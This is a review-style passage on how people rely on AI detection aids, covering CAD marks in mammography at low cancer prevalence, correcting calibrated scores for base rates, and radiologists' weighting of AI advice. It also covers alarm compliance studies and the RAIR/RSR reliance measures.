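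When masses were rare, the boxes reduced missed cancers overall from 20% to about 10%, but raised false alarms from 13% to about 36%. In 1,000 images with 20 cancers, this means two more cancers found and roughly 220 more false alarms. The group averages give a d' of about 2.0 without boxes and 1.6 with them, so the boxes seem to have made people more willing to report a mass without making them better at recognising one. This lower criterion counteracts the low-prevalence effect, but telling people to call more cases positive might have done the same.

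### When the advice appears and how it is worded

A box shown with the image can draw the eye before the person has formed a view. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) compared simple marks with an interactive system in an artificial task modelled on screening. Simple marks made people more likely to miss targets that the software had not marked, and this effect was larger at low prevalence. The interactive system, in which people clicked on part of the display to see the software's assessment of it, did not have this effect.

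*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared ways of presenting the detection system's boxes in two experiments, each with 20 students and cancers in 10% of images. In the first experiment, the box appeared either at once or only if participants requested it after giving an initial answer. Participants missed fewer cancers when the box appeared at once (26% against 32%) but raised more false alarms (30% against 17%).

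Both differences probably arose mainly because participants asked for the box on only 34% of trials. They asked about as often when there was a cancer (40%) as when there wasn't (35%), so they were not saving the software's help for the images where they needed it. Kunar suggests that people in the experiments by Drew and colleagues used the interactive system more because they earned points for good results.

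In the second experiment, participants always gave a first answer, then saw the box and answered again. They missed 21% of cancers this way and 29% when the box appeared with the image, with no significant difference in false alarms. The advantage came from images where the box was in the wrong place. Where the box was right, delaying it raised the share of cancers missed from 6% to 11%. Which order is better therefore depends on how often the software errs, and the simulated software failed to mark 40% of the cancers correctly. Kunar nevertheless recommends showing the box after a first answer in all clinical settings.

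The second look lasted about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, so participants were probably deciding whether to believe the box rather than searching again. A wrong box may have helped by making them think they had overlooked something. Any "present" answer counted as a detection, so some participants may have been right by luck while looking at the wrong spot.

Advice can also be a message beside the image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, varied the wording in four experiments with 36 to 39 students each, again with cancers in 10% of images. The message read either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". In two experiments it appeared only when the simulated software flagged an image for cancer. In the other two, all the remaining images carried the opposite message ("Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely"). The software was right on two thirds of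 the images with cancer and two thirds of those without. At this base rate, only 18% of its cancer messages were correct.

False alarms rose when the software wrongly suggested a cancer, whatever the wording. Misses depended more on the design of the messages. People missed more cancers when every image carried a message, which suggests that reading "Cancer Absent" discourages searching more than seeing no message does. They missed the fewest when "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that design in clinics, but the evidence for it is modest. Wording alone had no significant effect on misses, and in the experiment that showed "Cancer Likely" on some images, people missed more cancers with the message than without it, a reversal the researchers could not explain.

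Participants' positive calls were right 61% to 68% of the time on average, far more often than the software's, so they were not simply obeying its messages. Neither this study nor Kunar's had a condition without advice, so the two studies can show which presentation worked best at a base rate of 10%, but not whether participants did better with any presentation than they would have alone.

### A screening model in a set with 50% cancers

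All the experiments above used simulated advice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists use a commercial model on real mammograms. Their study had the opposite mismatch, because the model was set up for screening but the test set had a high proportion of cancers.

Three breast radiologists read 758 examinations from screening at the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013. Half the women received a breast cancer diagnosis within two years, but nobody told the radiologists what share had cancer. They read the examinations as they would in Swedish screening, where two people read each one and any suspicion leads to a joint discussion about whether to recall the woman. At least six weeks later, they read the set again with the model's score from 0 to 100 and its marks on suspicious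 areas. The threshold for a positive result was a score of 40, which came from an earlier study that had matched the model's specificity to that of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

The original screening decisions provided a third comparison. The d' and c columns are calculated from the rates using the formulas for two bell curves of equal width.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' | c |
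|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study radiologists without the model | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study radiologists with the model | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Model alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

(The paper's abstract gives the original specificity as 323 of 379. The results table has 373, which matches the 98%.)

Without the model, the study radiologists found many more of the cancers than the original readers had, but they would have recalled a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and unconsciously became more inclined to recall women. The change in c fits that account and is in the same direction as the difference between clinic and laboratory in the Boston hospital study.

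But a shift in criterion can't explain the fall in d' from 2.4 to 1.3. The original readers could see the woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported. The study radiologists had neither, and they had no earlier mammograms for comparison. They were also different people from the original readers, and their decisions didn't affect patients. The design also favours the original readers because a cancer that nobody diagnosed within two years counts as a healthy case, so a study radiologist who spotted it would be scored as having made a false alarm.

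With the model's help, the radiologists became more conservative again. Compared with their first session, they missed 39 cancers they had previously found and found 16 they had previously missed, a net loss of 23, while false recalls fell from 124 to 53. The losses were mostly small tumours. The number of invasive cancers found dropped from 134 to 119 among those of 15 mm or less, and from 134 to 128 among larger ones.

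When the radiologists changed a call, it was nearly always from positive to negative. They dropped 66 positive calls in one reader position (which two radiologists shared) and 102 in the other, and changed only six calls from negative to positive across both positions. The settings would produce this imbalance, since the radiologists had flagged 59% of the examinations without help and the model flagged 36%, so most disagreements were over examinations that only the radiologist had flagged. Dropping the call was right 62% of the time for the first position and 69% for the second. The radiologists mostly dropped findings they had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, and very rarely those they had rated 4 or 5.

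Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that a model shifts radiologists towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity. If so, the same model could have the opposite effect in real screening, where the original readers were more conservative than the model (their sensitivity was 61% and the model's was 69%). Moving towards the model would make them recall more women, not fewer. Results from a balanced set could therefore be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

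The study has other weaknesses. Two of the three radiologists co-wrote the paper. The session with the model always came second, so the researchers could not separate the model's effect from practice or a change of habits. Practice may well explain part of the drop in average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. It is less likely to explain the fall in recalls, because radiologists who had already seen the set had more reason to expect cancer, which should have made them recall more. The researchers also tested the model at only one base rate, in a cancer-rich set, so its effect on the same readers where cancer is rare is an inference.

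These figures also show how misleading it can be to apply readers' error rates measured at one base rate to another. At a screening prevalence of 0.5%, the unaided study radiologists' specificity would mean recalling about 325 healthy women per 1,000, compared with 16 at the original readers' specificity. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* made a similar conversion for a prevalence of 0.6% and arrived at recall rates of 17% to 21%.

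To remedy the weakness of alerts, Wolfe suggested letting the model sort images by risk. This has the same problem, because sorting changes the class balance of each pile. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to recall women more readily from the high-risk pile and less readily from the low-risk pile, where they would then be less likely to find a cancer that the model had missed.

### Lay observers and radiologists

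In both the Warwick experiments and the Swedish study, people's answers moved towards the model's, which helped or harmed depending on where the model was wrong. None of these studies used a base rate below 2%, and the simulated models made far more errors than a good current system would. The number and kind of a model's errors can change how people treat its advice, whatever the base rate.

Lay participants and radiologists probably differ most in how a mark helps them. The Warwick researchers placed each tumour so that it was easy to recognise once a participant looked straight at it. Most misses therefore happened because participants didn't look in the right place, which a box fixes at once. Radiologists also overlook tumours, but much of their difficulty is deciding whether something they have seen is dangerous. A mark gives them a second opinion to weigh against their own. Consistent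 with this, the Swedish radiologists tended to give way on doubtful findings but not on obvious ones.

Effort differs too. Participants in the Warwick experiments often spent about a second on an image, and Kunar discarded 14% of the responses in her first experiment because they were too fast or too slow. One student answered within a fifth of a second on most trials of one condition. Such participants may rely on a box to save effort, or click past everything, as a radiologist responsible for a patient would not.

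Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect of missing marks. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues in which radiologists were more likely to overlook masses the software had not marked, in a set where 45 of 110 images had a mass. They also note that radiologists in a study by Hupse and colleagues, much like the students, made little use of marks they had to request. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions too little weight, which should limit both the harm from false alerts and the benefit from correct ones. None of these studies gave radiologists the same model at two base rates, so the drop from helpful to harmful that Wolfe's laboratory reported has not yet been tested directly among professionals. Prospective screening studies come closer to such a test, because in them radiologists use a model where cancer is rare.

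## Do people use the base rate when they read a score?

In the most direct test so far, radiologists gave the base rate too little weight when they estimated the chance of cancer from a detection system's result. But users shouldn't always apply the base rate themselves. They need to when they see only a flag, because a flag doesn't show how common positives are. A calibrated risk score already includes a base rate, so applying it again would count it twice. The user instead needs to check whether the included base rate fits the cases at hand.

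### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Suppose a model's scores are calibrated on a set in which half the cases are positive. Of every 100 cases with a score of 80%, 80 are positive and 20 are negative. A clinic then adopts the model, but only 1% of its patients have the disease. Positives are 50 times rarer than in the balanced set and negatives are almost twice as common, so the 80 positives become 1.6 and the 20 negatives become 39.6. Of the clinic's patients with a score of 80%, only 1.6 in 41.2, or about 4%, have the disease.

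In odds, the same correction is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

Here the old odds are 4 to 1, the odds at the old base rate are 1 to 1 and the odds at the new one are 1 to 99. The result is 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%. Other scores from the same model change as follows:

| Score calibrated on 50% positives | Meaning where 10% are positive | Meaning where 1% are positive |
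|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 80% | 31% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 68% | 16% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so AUC stays the same, but it changes the score at which someone should act. At a base rate of 1%, the man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer should wait for an uncorrected score of about 96%. Even a model that is well calibrated on the original data needs this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates this with simulated data, in which even the best possible classifier gives wrong probabilities once the base rate changes.

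The formula is exact only if nothing but the base rate has changed, so that positives in the new population look like positives in the old one and negatives look like negatives. Statisticians call this condition label shift. This condition can easily fail in a screening clinic, for example if its cancers are smaller than those in the hospital data used to build the model. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) shows that under label shift the model's AUC must be the same in both populations, so a different AUC rules label shift out, although an identical AUC doesn't prove it.

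Errors in the original score also carry over to the adjusted one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error stays the same size in log odds but can grow or shrink in probability. In one case from the table, a model gives a score of 99% when 99.9% would have been right. Almost nobody using the model on a balanced set would notice, but at a base rate of 1%, the same error gives an adjusted probability of 50% instead of 91%.

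Users may also struggle to find out which base rate a score reflects. It is normally the share of positives in the training data, according to *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), but developers sometimes rebalance that data or recalibrate the model afterwards, and users may never learn of it. The base rate among new cases may be unknown too. The same paper tests a method that estimates it from the model's scores on those cases, without knowing which are positive. In a simulation with deliberately distorted scores, the estimates got worse as calibration worsened, but they stayed far closer to the true base rate than with no correction.

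*Who Wrote This?* (2026) discusses an example outside medicine, a detector's report that an essay is "98% AI-generated". A teacher may read this as a 98% chance that the student cheated. That reading can be correct only if AI-written essays are about as common in the teacher's class as in the data used to calibrate the detector.

### Counting the base rate twice

Someone who has learned to beware of base-rate neglect can make the opposite mistake of counting the base rate twice. Suppose the clinic's software already corrects for the base rate and displays 4%. A doctor who remembers that only 1% of patients have the disease might multiply the odds by 1/99 again, which would change them from 4 to 99 to 4 to 9,801, or 0.04%.

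That answer is wrong in direction as well as size, because it turns evidence for the disease into evidence against it. The displayed 4% meant that this patient's risk was four times the average. After the second correction, the risk appears to be a twenty-fifth of the average.

A user can avoid both mistakes by checking what the number measures. Sensitivity is how often the model flags people who have the condition, and the false-alarm rate is how often it flags people who don't. A user has to combine these rates with the base rate to get the probability that a patient has the condition, whereas a calibrated score already gives that probability.

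### Estimating cancer risk from a verdict alone

In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can calculate the probability that a flagged case is positive. They recruited 28 radiologists at two annual meetings of the Radiological Society of North America. On each trial, a radiologist saw the base rate of breast cancer in a group of patients, the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of an imaginary detection system, and the system's verdict on one mammogram, but not the mammogram itself. The radiologist then used a slider to give the percentage chance that the mammogram contained cancer.

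The base rate was 0.5% or 5%, the sensitivity was 95% or 100%, and the false-alarm rate ranged from 5% to 95%. For example, with a base rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a positive verdict means an 8.7% chance of cancer. The radiologists had as much time as they wanted and took about 40 seconds per answer.

The radiologists' estimates were 30 percentage points too high on average, and those of 25 lay participants who did the same task were 37 points too high. Answers varied widely in both groups, and the largest overestimate by a radiologist was 100 points.

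The correct answer under Bayes' rule is below 10% in 36 of the experiment's 40 combinations and averages about 5%, so there was little room to guess too low. A person who moved the slider at random would have overestimated by about 45 percentage points on average, and the radiologists did only a little better than that. Some of their error may have come from confusion about an unfamiliar calculation, which would push estimates upwards on this scale even without a specific bias.

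Branch and colleagues looked for specific biases by checking which information participants' answers depended on. They infer that radiologists neglected the base rate, gave too much weight to the system's verdict, and ignored the false-alarm rate when the verdict was negative. The base rate had no statistically significant effect on the radiologists' estimates, but it did affect the lay participants' estimates.

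This contrast is weak evidence that training in radiology makes people worse at using base rates. Each lay participant gave 80 estimates and each radiologist only 20, so the lay group provided 2,000 data points against 560, which made a small effect easier to detect in the lay group. Ignoring the false-alarm rate after a negative verdict also had little effect on accuracy here, because the rate never changed the correct answer by more than about five points in these combinations.

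Base-rate neglect cannot explain all the errors either. A system with 100% sensitivity detects every cancer, so the chance of cancer after a negative result is zero at any base rate. The radiologists also overestimated the chance of cancer after a negative result in trials with such a system. Based on statistical comparisons, the researchers also rejected the idea that participants had simply reported the system's sensitivity as the probability of cancer.

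The lay participants also decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. They recalled 83% of women with a positive verdict and 38% of those with a negative one, and their decisions tracked their probability estimates. Reasonable caution could explain some of these recalls, since the researchers left it to participants to weigh a missed cancer against a needless recall. But caution can't justify recalling women whose chance of cancer was zero, and participants recalled many of them. The radiologists did not do this task, so the experiment can't show how their mistaken estimates would affect patients.

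### Combining a score with one's own judgement

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied the more realistic case in which the person and the model both have evidence. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients and gave a probability for each possible finding. The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's probabilities, which gave four conditions, from the X-ray alone to the X-ray with both additions.

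Clinical history reduced the average error in the radiologists' probabilities by 4%. The AI's predictions had no significant effect on that error, even though they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the predictions did bring the radiologists' probabilities closer to the AI's, by 18% on average. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a low probability and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one, and these effects cancelled out.

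To explain this, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal user of Bayes' rule. A radiologist's own probability already includes some base rate, and so does the AI's score. Multiplying the two sets of odds would therefore count the base rate twice. The model of belief updating avoids this by dividing the odds implied by the AI's score by the base-rate odds, which leaves only the strength of the AI's evidence:

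log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The weight b measures how heavily a radiologist relies on the AI's evidence, and d measures how heavily they rely on their own judgement. An ideal radiologist has b = d = 1, provided that the strength of the AI's evidence is measured after allowing for what the radiologist already knows. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist underweights the AI relative to their own judgement, which the paper calls automation neglect.

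The estimates come from the 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays with and without the AI. The best-fitting version has b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. At that value of b, AI evidence that should multiply the odds by eight multiplies them by only about 1.7.

That version also assumes that radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, and it fits much better than versions in which they allow for overlap. The overlap is large, because both have looked at the same X-ray. For example, if a finding has a base rate of 10%, the radiologist and the AI might each put its probability at 30%. If their evidence were independent, the right combined answer would be 62%, since each observation would have raised the odds nearly fourfold. If both had noticed the same shadow, the AI would add nothing and the answer would still be 30%. Someone with the estimated weights would answer about 40%,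 which is too low for independent evidence and too high for identical evidence.

A person can therefore give the AI too little weight overall and still follow it too far in particular cases. In 22.5% of the assessments, a radiologist who allowed for the overlap should have responded to the AI's prediction by moving their estimate in the opposite direction from one who ignored it. In those assessments, the AI's help increased the average error by about four percentage points.

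It is less certain that radiologists favour their own evidence than that they ignore the overlap. The main estimates use radiologists' stated probabilities without adjustment. When the researchers first adjusted those probabilities to match how often the findings were actually present, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, which would mean that radiologists underused the AI's evidence and their own almost equally. The version in which they ignore the overlap still fitted best.

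A calibrated model's average score equals the base rate, but in the largest part of the experiment the AI's scores averaged about 31%, while only about 15% of the findings were present. A radiologist who took a score of 30% literally could have mistaken an average result for a warning. The researchers attribute the harm from middling scores to the neglected overlap, but this mistake might explain some of it.

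The study counted a finding as "present" if five chest specialists, who read every case with its clinical history, gave it an average probability above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with that panel. When the researchers instead used the consensus of the other participants as the standard, the AI outperformed only 43% of the radiologists. The average effect of showing its predictions was close to zero under both standards. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that had no access to clinical histories. Radiologists might give more weight to a current model, and would lose more by ignoring it.

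### Is overreliance a form of base-rate neglect?

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, propose that people often ignore the base rate. In their account, a user who accepts a model's suggestion without further thought has ignored what was known beforehand and treated the model's reliability as the probability that the suggestion is right. The user may have assumed that both answers were equally likely to begin with, or may have confused sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV).

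Researchers who define overreliance as an error of reasoning can look for it in how people combine the evidence, without waiting for the outcome. Counting how often people follow wrong advice requires knowing the right answer, which may come years later or never for decisions about parole or hiring.

The results from Branch and colleagues partly support this account. Their participants relied heavily on the verdict, and the radiologists made little use of the base rate. The results from Agarwal and colleagues suggest the opposite. In their formula, a person who discarded all prior information and fully accepted the AI's evidence would have b = 1 and d = 0. The radiologists' estimated weights were nearly the reverse, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a similar pattern among participants who judged whether people in photographs were over 21. They were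 right 61.8% of the time before seeing an AI's recommendation and 66.2% afterwards, while the AI alone was right 76.3% of the time. The way they updated their beliefs did not change during the experiment.

These results don't rule out base-rate neglect among the radiologists, because d covers everything they believed before seeing the AI's prediction. It combines the rarity of the finding with what they saw on the X-ray, and they could have neglected the rarity while relying on what they saw. But the results show that neglecting the base rate need not lead to overreliance on the AI.

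People may favour the evidence most specific to the case, which would reconcile the experiments. In the task with no mammogram, that evidence was the system's verdict, so people relied on it and neglected the base rate. When radiologists had an X-ray, they favoured their own reading and underweighted other information, including the AI's output. If so, base-rate neglect should produce overreliance mainly where users have little evidence of their own, as when a clerk sees only an alert and a name. No experiment has yet tested this by giving the same people the same model with and without the case to examine.

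Whether people need to apply a base rate also depends on the form of the advice. Mikhaylova and colleagues have in mind a verdict with known error rates, which has to be combined with a base rate to be interpreted. CheXpert's output was a probability. A well-calibrated probability already reflects the base rate, so someone who accepted one without question would be neglecting their own evidence but not the base rate.

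Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reanalysed data from an experiment on forensic decisions and found that biased reasoning may vary from case to case rather than being a stable trait of the person. This fits the idea that the balance of evidence in each case matters. They also argue that a more accurate AI could make overreliance worse, but this doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone. At a base rate of 1%, someone who mistakes sensitivity for PPV overestimates the chance that a flag is correct by about 72 percentage points if the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, but by only 49 points if both are 99%. Overreliance would get worse only if users became more willing to accept flags by enough to outweigh the improvement in the flags.

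Their remedy is an interface that does the calculation. The user first reads the case and states a probability. The system then shows the AI's verdict and error rates, computes the combined probability, and lets the user move a slider to see how the starting probability affects the result. The interface is a prototype, and no trial has yet tested whether it helps. If the user's starting probability comes from the same image that the AI analysed, plain Bayes' rule will count the shared evidence twice, which is one of the two errors that Agarwal and colleagues found in the radiology experiment. The interface would work better if the starting probability came from the base rate alone, or from information the AI did not have.

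### Ways to convey a base rate

Stating a base rate can change people's behaviour even when they calculate badly. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two studies by Reed and colleagues, in which 22 experienced radiologists looked for abnormalities in sets of 30 chest X-rays. Half the images in every set were abnormal, but the researchers told the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images. The radiologists viewed the normal images for an average of 8 to 10 seconds when they expected few abnormalities and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected many. Longer viewing isn't necessarily better, and neither study involved a model.

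Stating the base rate helps less with numerical estimates. Branch and colleagues showed radiologists the base rate on every trial. Participants in research on reoffending were also told the true share of defendants who would reoffend, but they still overestimated it.

A common suggestion for making such numbers easier to use is to replace a probability such as 0.5% with a natural frequency such as 5 in 1,000. Von Felten and colleagues describe this as a proposed way to reduce base-rate neglect. Branch and colleagues showed every rate in both forms, and the large errors remained. Since no group saw probabilities alone, their experiment doesn't show whether the counts helped a little or not at all.

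Branch and colleagues also tested a weak version of the method. They converted each rate separately, which left the reader to combine them. A fuller version follows one group of people through the test. For example, of 1,000 women, 5 have cancer and the system flags all 5, but it also flags about 50 of the 995 healthy women. The reader can then see that 5 of 55 flagged women have cancer, about 9%. Branch and colleagues' results don't show whether this fuller format helps, but they cite earlier work by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which changing how the problem was presented reduced errors.

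Experience with feedback has the best-documented effect on decisions, as the criterion shifts in visual search show, but people learn whatever rate the practice cases have. Short runs of frequent targets with feedback can therefore reduce misses when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most of the other remedies Wolfe's group tried in the laboratory failed. Some evidence suggested that these short runs also worked at airports, but the group had not tried them in radiology. Such practice would be a poor way to teach people what a flag means, because it makes them act as if positives were more common than they are.

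These studies measured viewing time, probability estimates and missed targets, so their results can't be placed on one scale. Someone searching an image may need practice, whereas someone interpreting a flag needs a probability, which software can calculate more reliably than a person. Branch and colleagues suggest that detection systems display the expected probability of cancer for each mammogram. Users then wouldn't have to do the base-rate calculation, but they would still have to combine the displayed probability with their own reading, and the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made errors at that step.

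## How do the number and kind of model errors change reliance?

People who hear many false alarms become slower to act on an alarm, and people who know that a system misses things keep checking for themselves. People may stop checking when a system almost never fails. Most of this evidence comes from research on alarms, which began decades before research on AI advice. Studies of AI advice add ways to measure what people do when they disagree with a model. These measures need many model errors, so participants usually see far more wrong advice than they would in real use. The studies can therefore measure how much harm a wrong suggestion does, but not how often that harm occurs.

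### Trusting an alarm and trusting silence

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to a warning system. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alarm sounds. Reliance, in the narrower sense alarm researchers use, is the tendency to do nothing while no alarm sounds.

In principle, compliance with alarms should depend on PPV, the chance that an alarm is right, and reliance on silence should depend on how often something is wrong when no alarm sounds. False alarms should therefore weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance on silence.

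Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who each used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was hard to read, and its permitted range changed on every trial. It failed on 40 of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group of eight worked without help, and the other three groups had an automated aid that spoke an alert when it detected a failure. Students with an imperfect aid knew which kind of error to expect.

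| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Correct silences | Students' d' | Seconds to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Students with the miss-prone aid behaved much as the theory predicts. They accepted every alarm, as quickly as students with the perfect aid did. They also watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, but their joystick control suffered.

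The aid prone to false alarms hurt performance more. Students who had it detected failures less well than students with no aid. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, but took 1.7 seconds to do so, compared with 0.4 seconds in the group with a perfect aid, and they accepted 35% of the false ones. Researchers call this loss of compliance the "cry wolf" effect. In this experiment, students mostly double-checked alarms rather than ignoring true ones.

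False alarms also weakened reliance on silence, which the theory does not predict. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet even before any alarm their joystick error was 243 units, against 182 in the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two. (The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant.)

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may therefore conclude that the aid is unreliable in general. They also consider whether students looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm, but doubt this because the students then responded slowly. Looking in advance would still have been sensible, since the aid that gave false alarms sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid.

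Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, which tracked people's eyes while they flew simulated drones. Frequent false alerts drew their gaze to the instruments and away from their other tasks. But Dixon and colleagues note that participants in the earlier studies typically met only two or three errors of a given kind, too few for firm conclusions, which is why they made the aids in their own experiment fail so often.

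### The same aids where failures are rare

Both imperfect aids in this experiment were right on 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. Their accuracy was equal only because half the trials contained a failure. If 1% of trials had a failure, the miss-prone aid would be right 99% of the time, and it would almost always be right when it gave no alarm. The false-alarm-prone aid would be right 21% of the time, and only about one in 80 of its alarms would be true. In the experiment, 56% of its alarms were true, so the students saw a much smaller share of false alarms than they would have if failures were rare.

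Operators of real warning systems usually face something closer to the second situation. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* points out that hazards are rare in many workplaces, so a designer who wants few misses has to accept many false alarms. It cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

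Where hazards are rare, a person who sensibly doubts alarms and trusts silence will therefore be least prepared for the occasional miss.

### Watching for a single failure

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing failures when reliability was constant, which the researchers attributed to complacency. This happened only when people had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability.

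In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both in a simple monitoring task and in a complex one done alongside other work. People who did the complex task by itself noticed the failure equally well early and late. People may have become less attentive in the simple task because it was dull, and in the complex one because they had other work to do.

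This resembles the low-prevalence effect, with the model's own failure as the rare target. Such experiments are uncommon because a participant who meets one failure supplies only one yes-or-no observation, so estimating a detection rate to within a few percentage points requires hundreds of people. Most researchers have instead shown each participant many failures, and so have measured behaviour when participants had little reason to become complacent.

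### Two ratios for reliance on advice

Studies of AI advice usually replace compliance and reliance on silence with a pair of ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one / all cases where the person began wrong and the model was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a right answer against wrong advice / all cases where the person began right and the model was wrong

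A perfect user of advice scores 1 on both measures. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes/no cases, a person working alone is right on 70% of them, and their errors are independent.

| First answer | Model's advice | Cases | What the person did | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 24 | Switched in 12 | RAIR = 12/24 = 0.50 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | Kept the answer in 10 | RSR = 10/14 = 0.71 |
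| Same as the model's | Either | 62 | Not counted | – |

This person ends with 78 right answers, up from 70. Someone who accepted all the advice would have an RSR of zero but get 80 right. The ratios measure how well people tell good advice from bad, but not how often each kind of disagreement occurs or how serious each error is. A decision-theoretic measure has to include both.

The two ratios also tend to move in opposite directions. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) observes that a person who strongly resists advice will reject both misleading suggestions and useful corrections. If someone switches in the same share of disagreements whether the advice is right or wrong, RAIR and RSR add up to 1. A sum above 1, such as the 1.21 in the example, means the person is telling right advice from wrong to some extent.

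*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a trade-off of this kind. When the model's explanations included examples, RAIR was higher than with explanations based on features alone, but RSR was lower than with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to switch to the model's answer, but not clearly better at judging when to do so. Results for such interventions are mixed overall. Among the studies they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis count seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which one worsened it, and six with no explicit effect.

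### Why these ratios need so many errors

RSR counts only cases in which the model was wrong and the person's initial answer was right. The example had 14 such cases out of 100. If the model were right 97% of the time, a participant would have to judge nearly 700 cases to produce 14.

Researchers therefore use weak models or add errors. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured overreliance and underreliance as shares of the same two kinds of disagreement. Each participant saw 30 problems, with advice from simulated assistants that were right 71% or 64% of the time, so a typical participant encountered about nine or eleven errors. That is enough to compare groups, though an individual's score would still be imprecise.

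People have to judge more cases to encounter a given number of misses when positives are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a model with 80% sensitivity misses only two positives per 1,000 cases, so someone would have to judge about 10,000 cases to encounter 20 misses.

RSR also depends on the kind of error, because it pools false flags with misses. A person might keep a right answer 90% of the time when the model raises a false flag, but only 40% of the time when the model misses a positive. In a balanced set where two thirds of the model's errors are misses, this person's RSR is about 0.57. At a base rate of 1%, where nearly all errors are false flags, it is about 0.89. The person responds to each kind of error the same way in both cases, but a researcher comparing the two figures might conclude that rare positives make people more independent. Reporting the ratio separately for false flags and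 misses would avoid this problem.

### A model that saw too much dengue

The experiment by von Felten and colleagues is one of the few to link a model's class balance to these ratios. It compared a model trained on equal numbers of cold, influenza and dengue fever cases with one trained mostly on dengue cases. Each of the 46 participants judged 60 fictitious patients per model from ten symptoms common to all three diseases. The model's suggestions were right for 30 of these patients and wrong for the other 30, whereas a random set of 60 would have contained about 11 errors by the balanced model and 16 by the skewed one.

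| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Sum | 1.13 | 0.87 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the difference in RAIR was much larger. Von Felten and colleagues took 0.33 as the level expected by chance. With the dengue-heavy model, 39 of the 46 participants scored below 0.33 on RAIR and above it on RSR, meaning that they largely kept their own answers. With the balanced model, only seven participants showed this pattern, and 20 scored above 0.33 on both measures.

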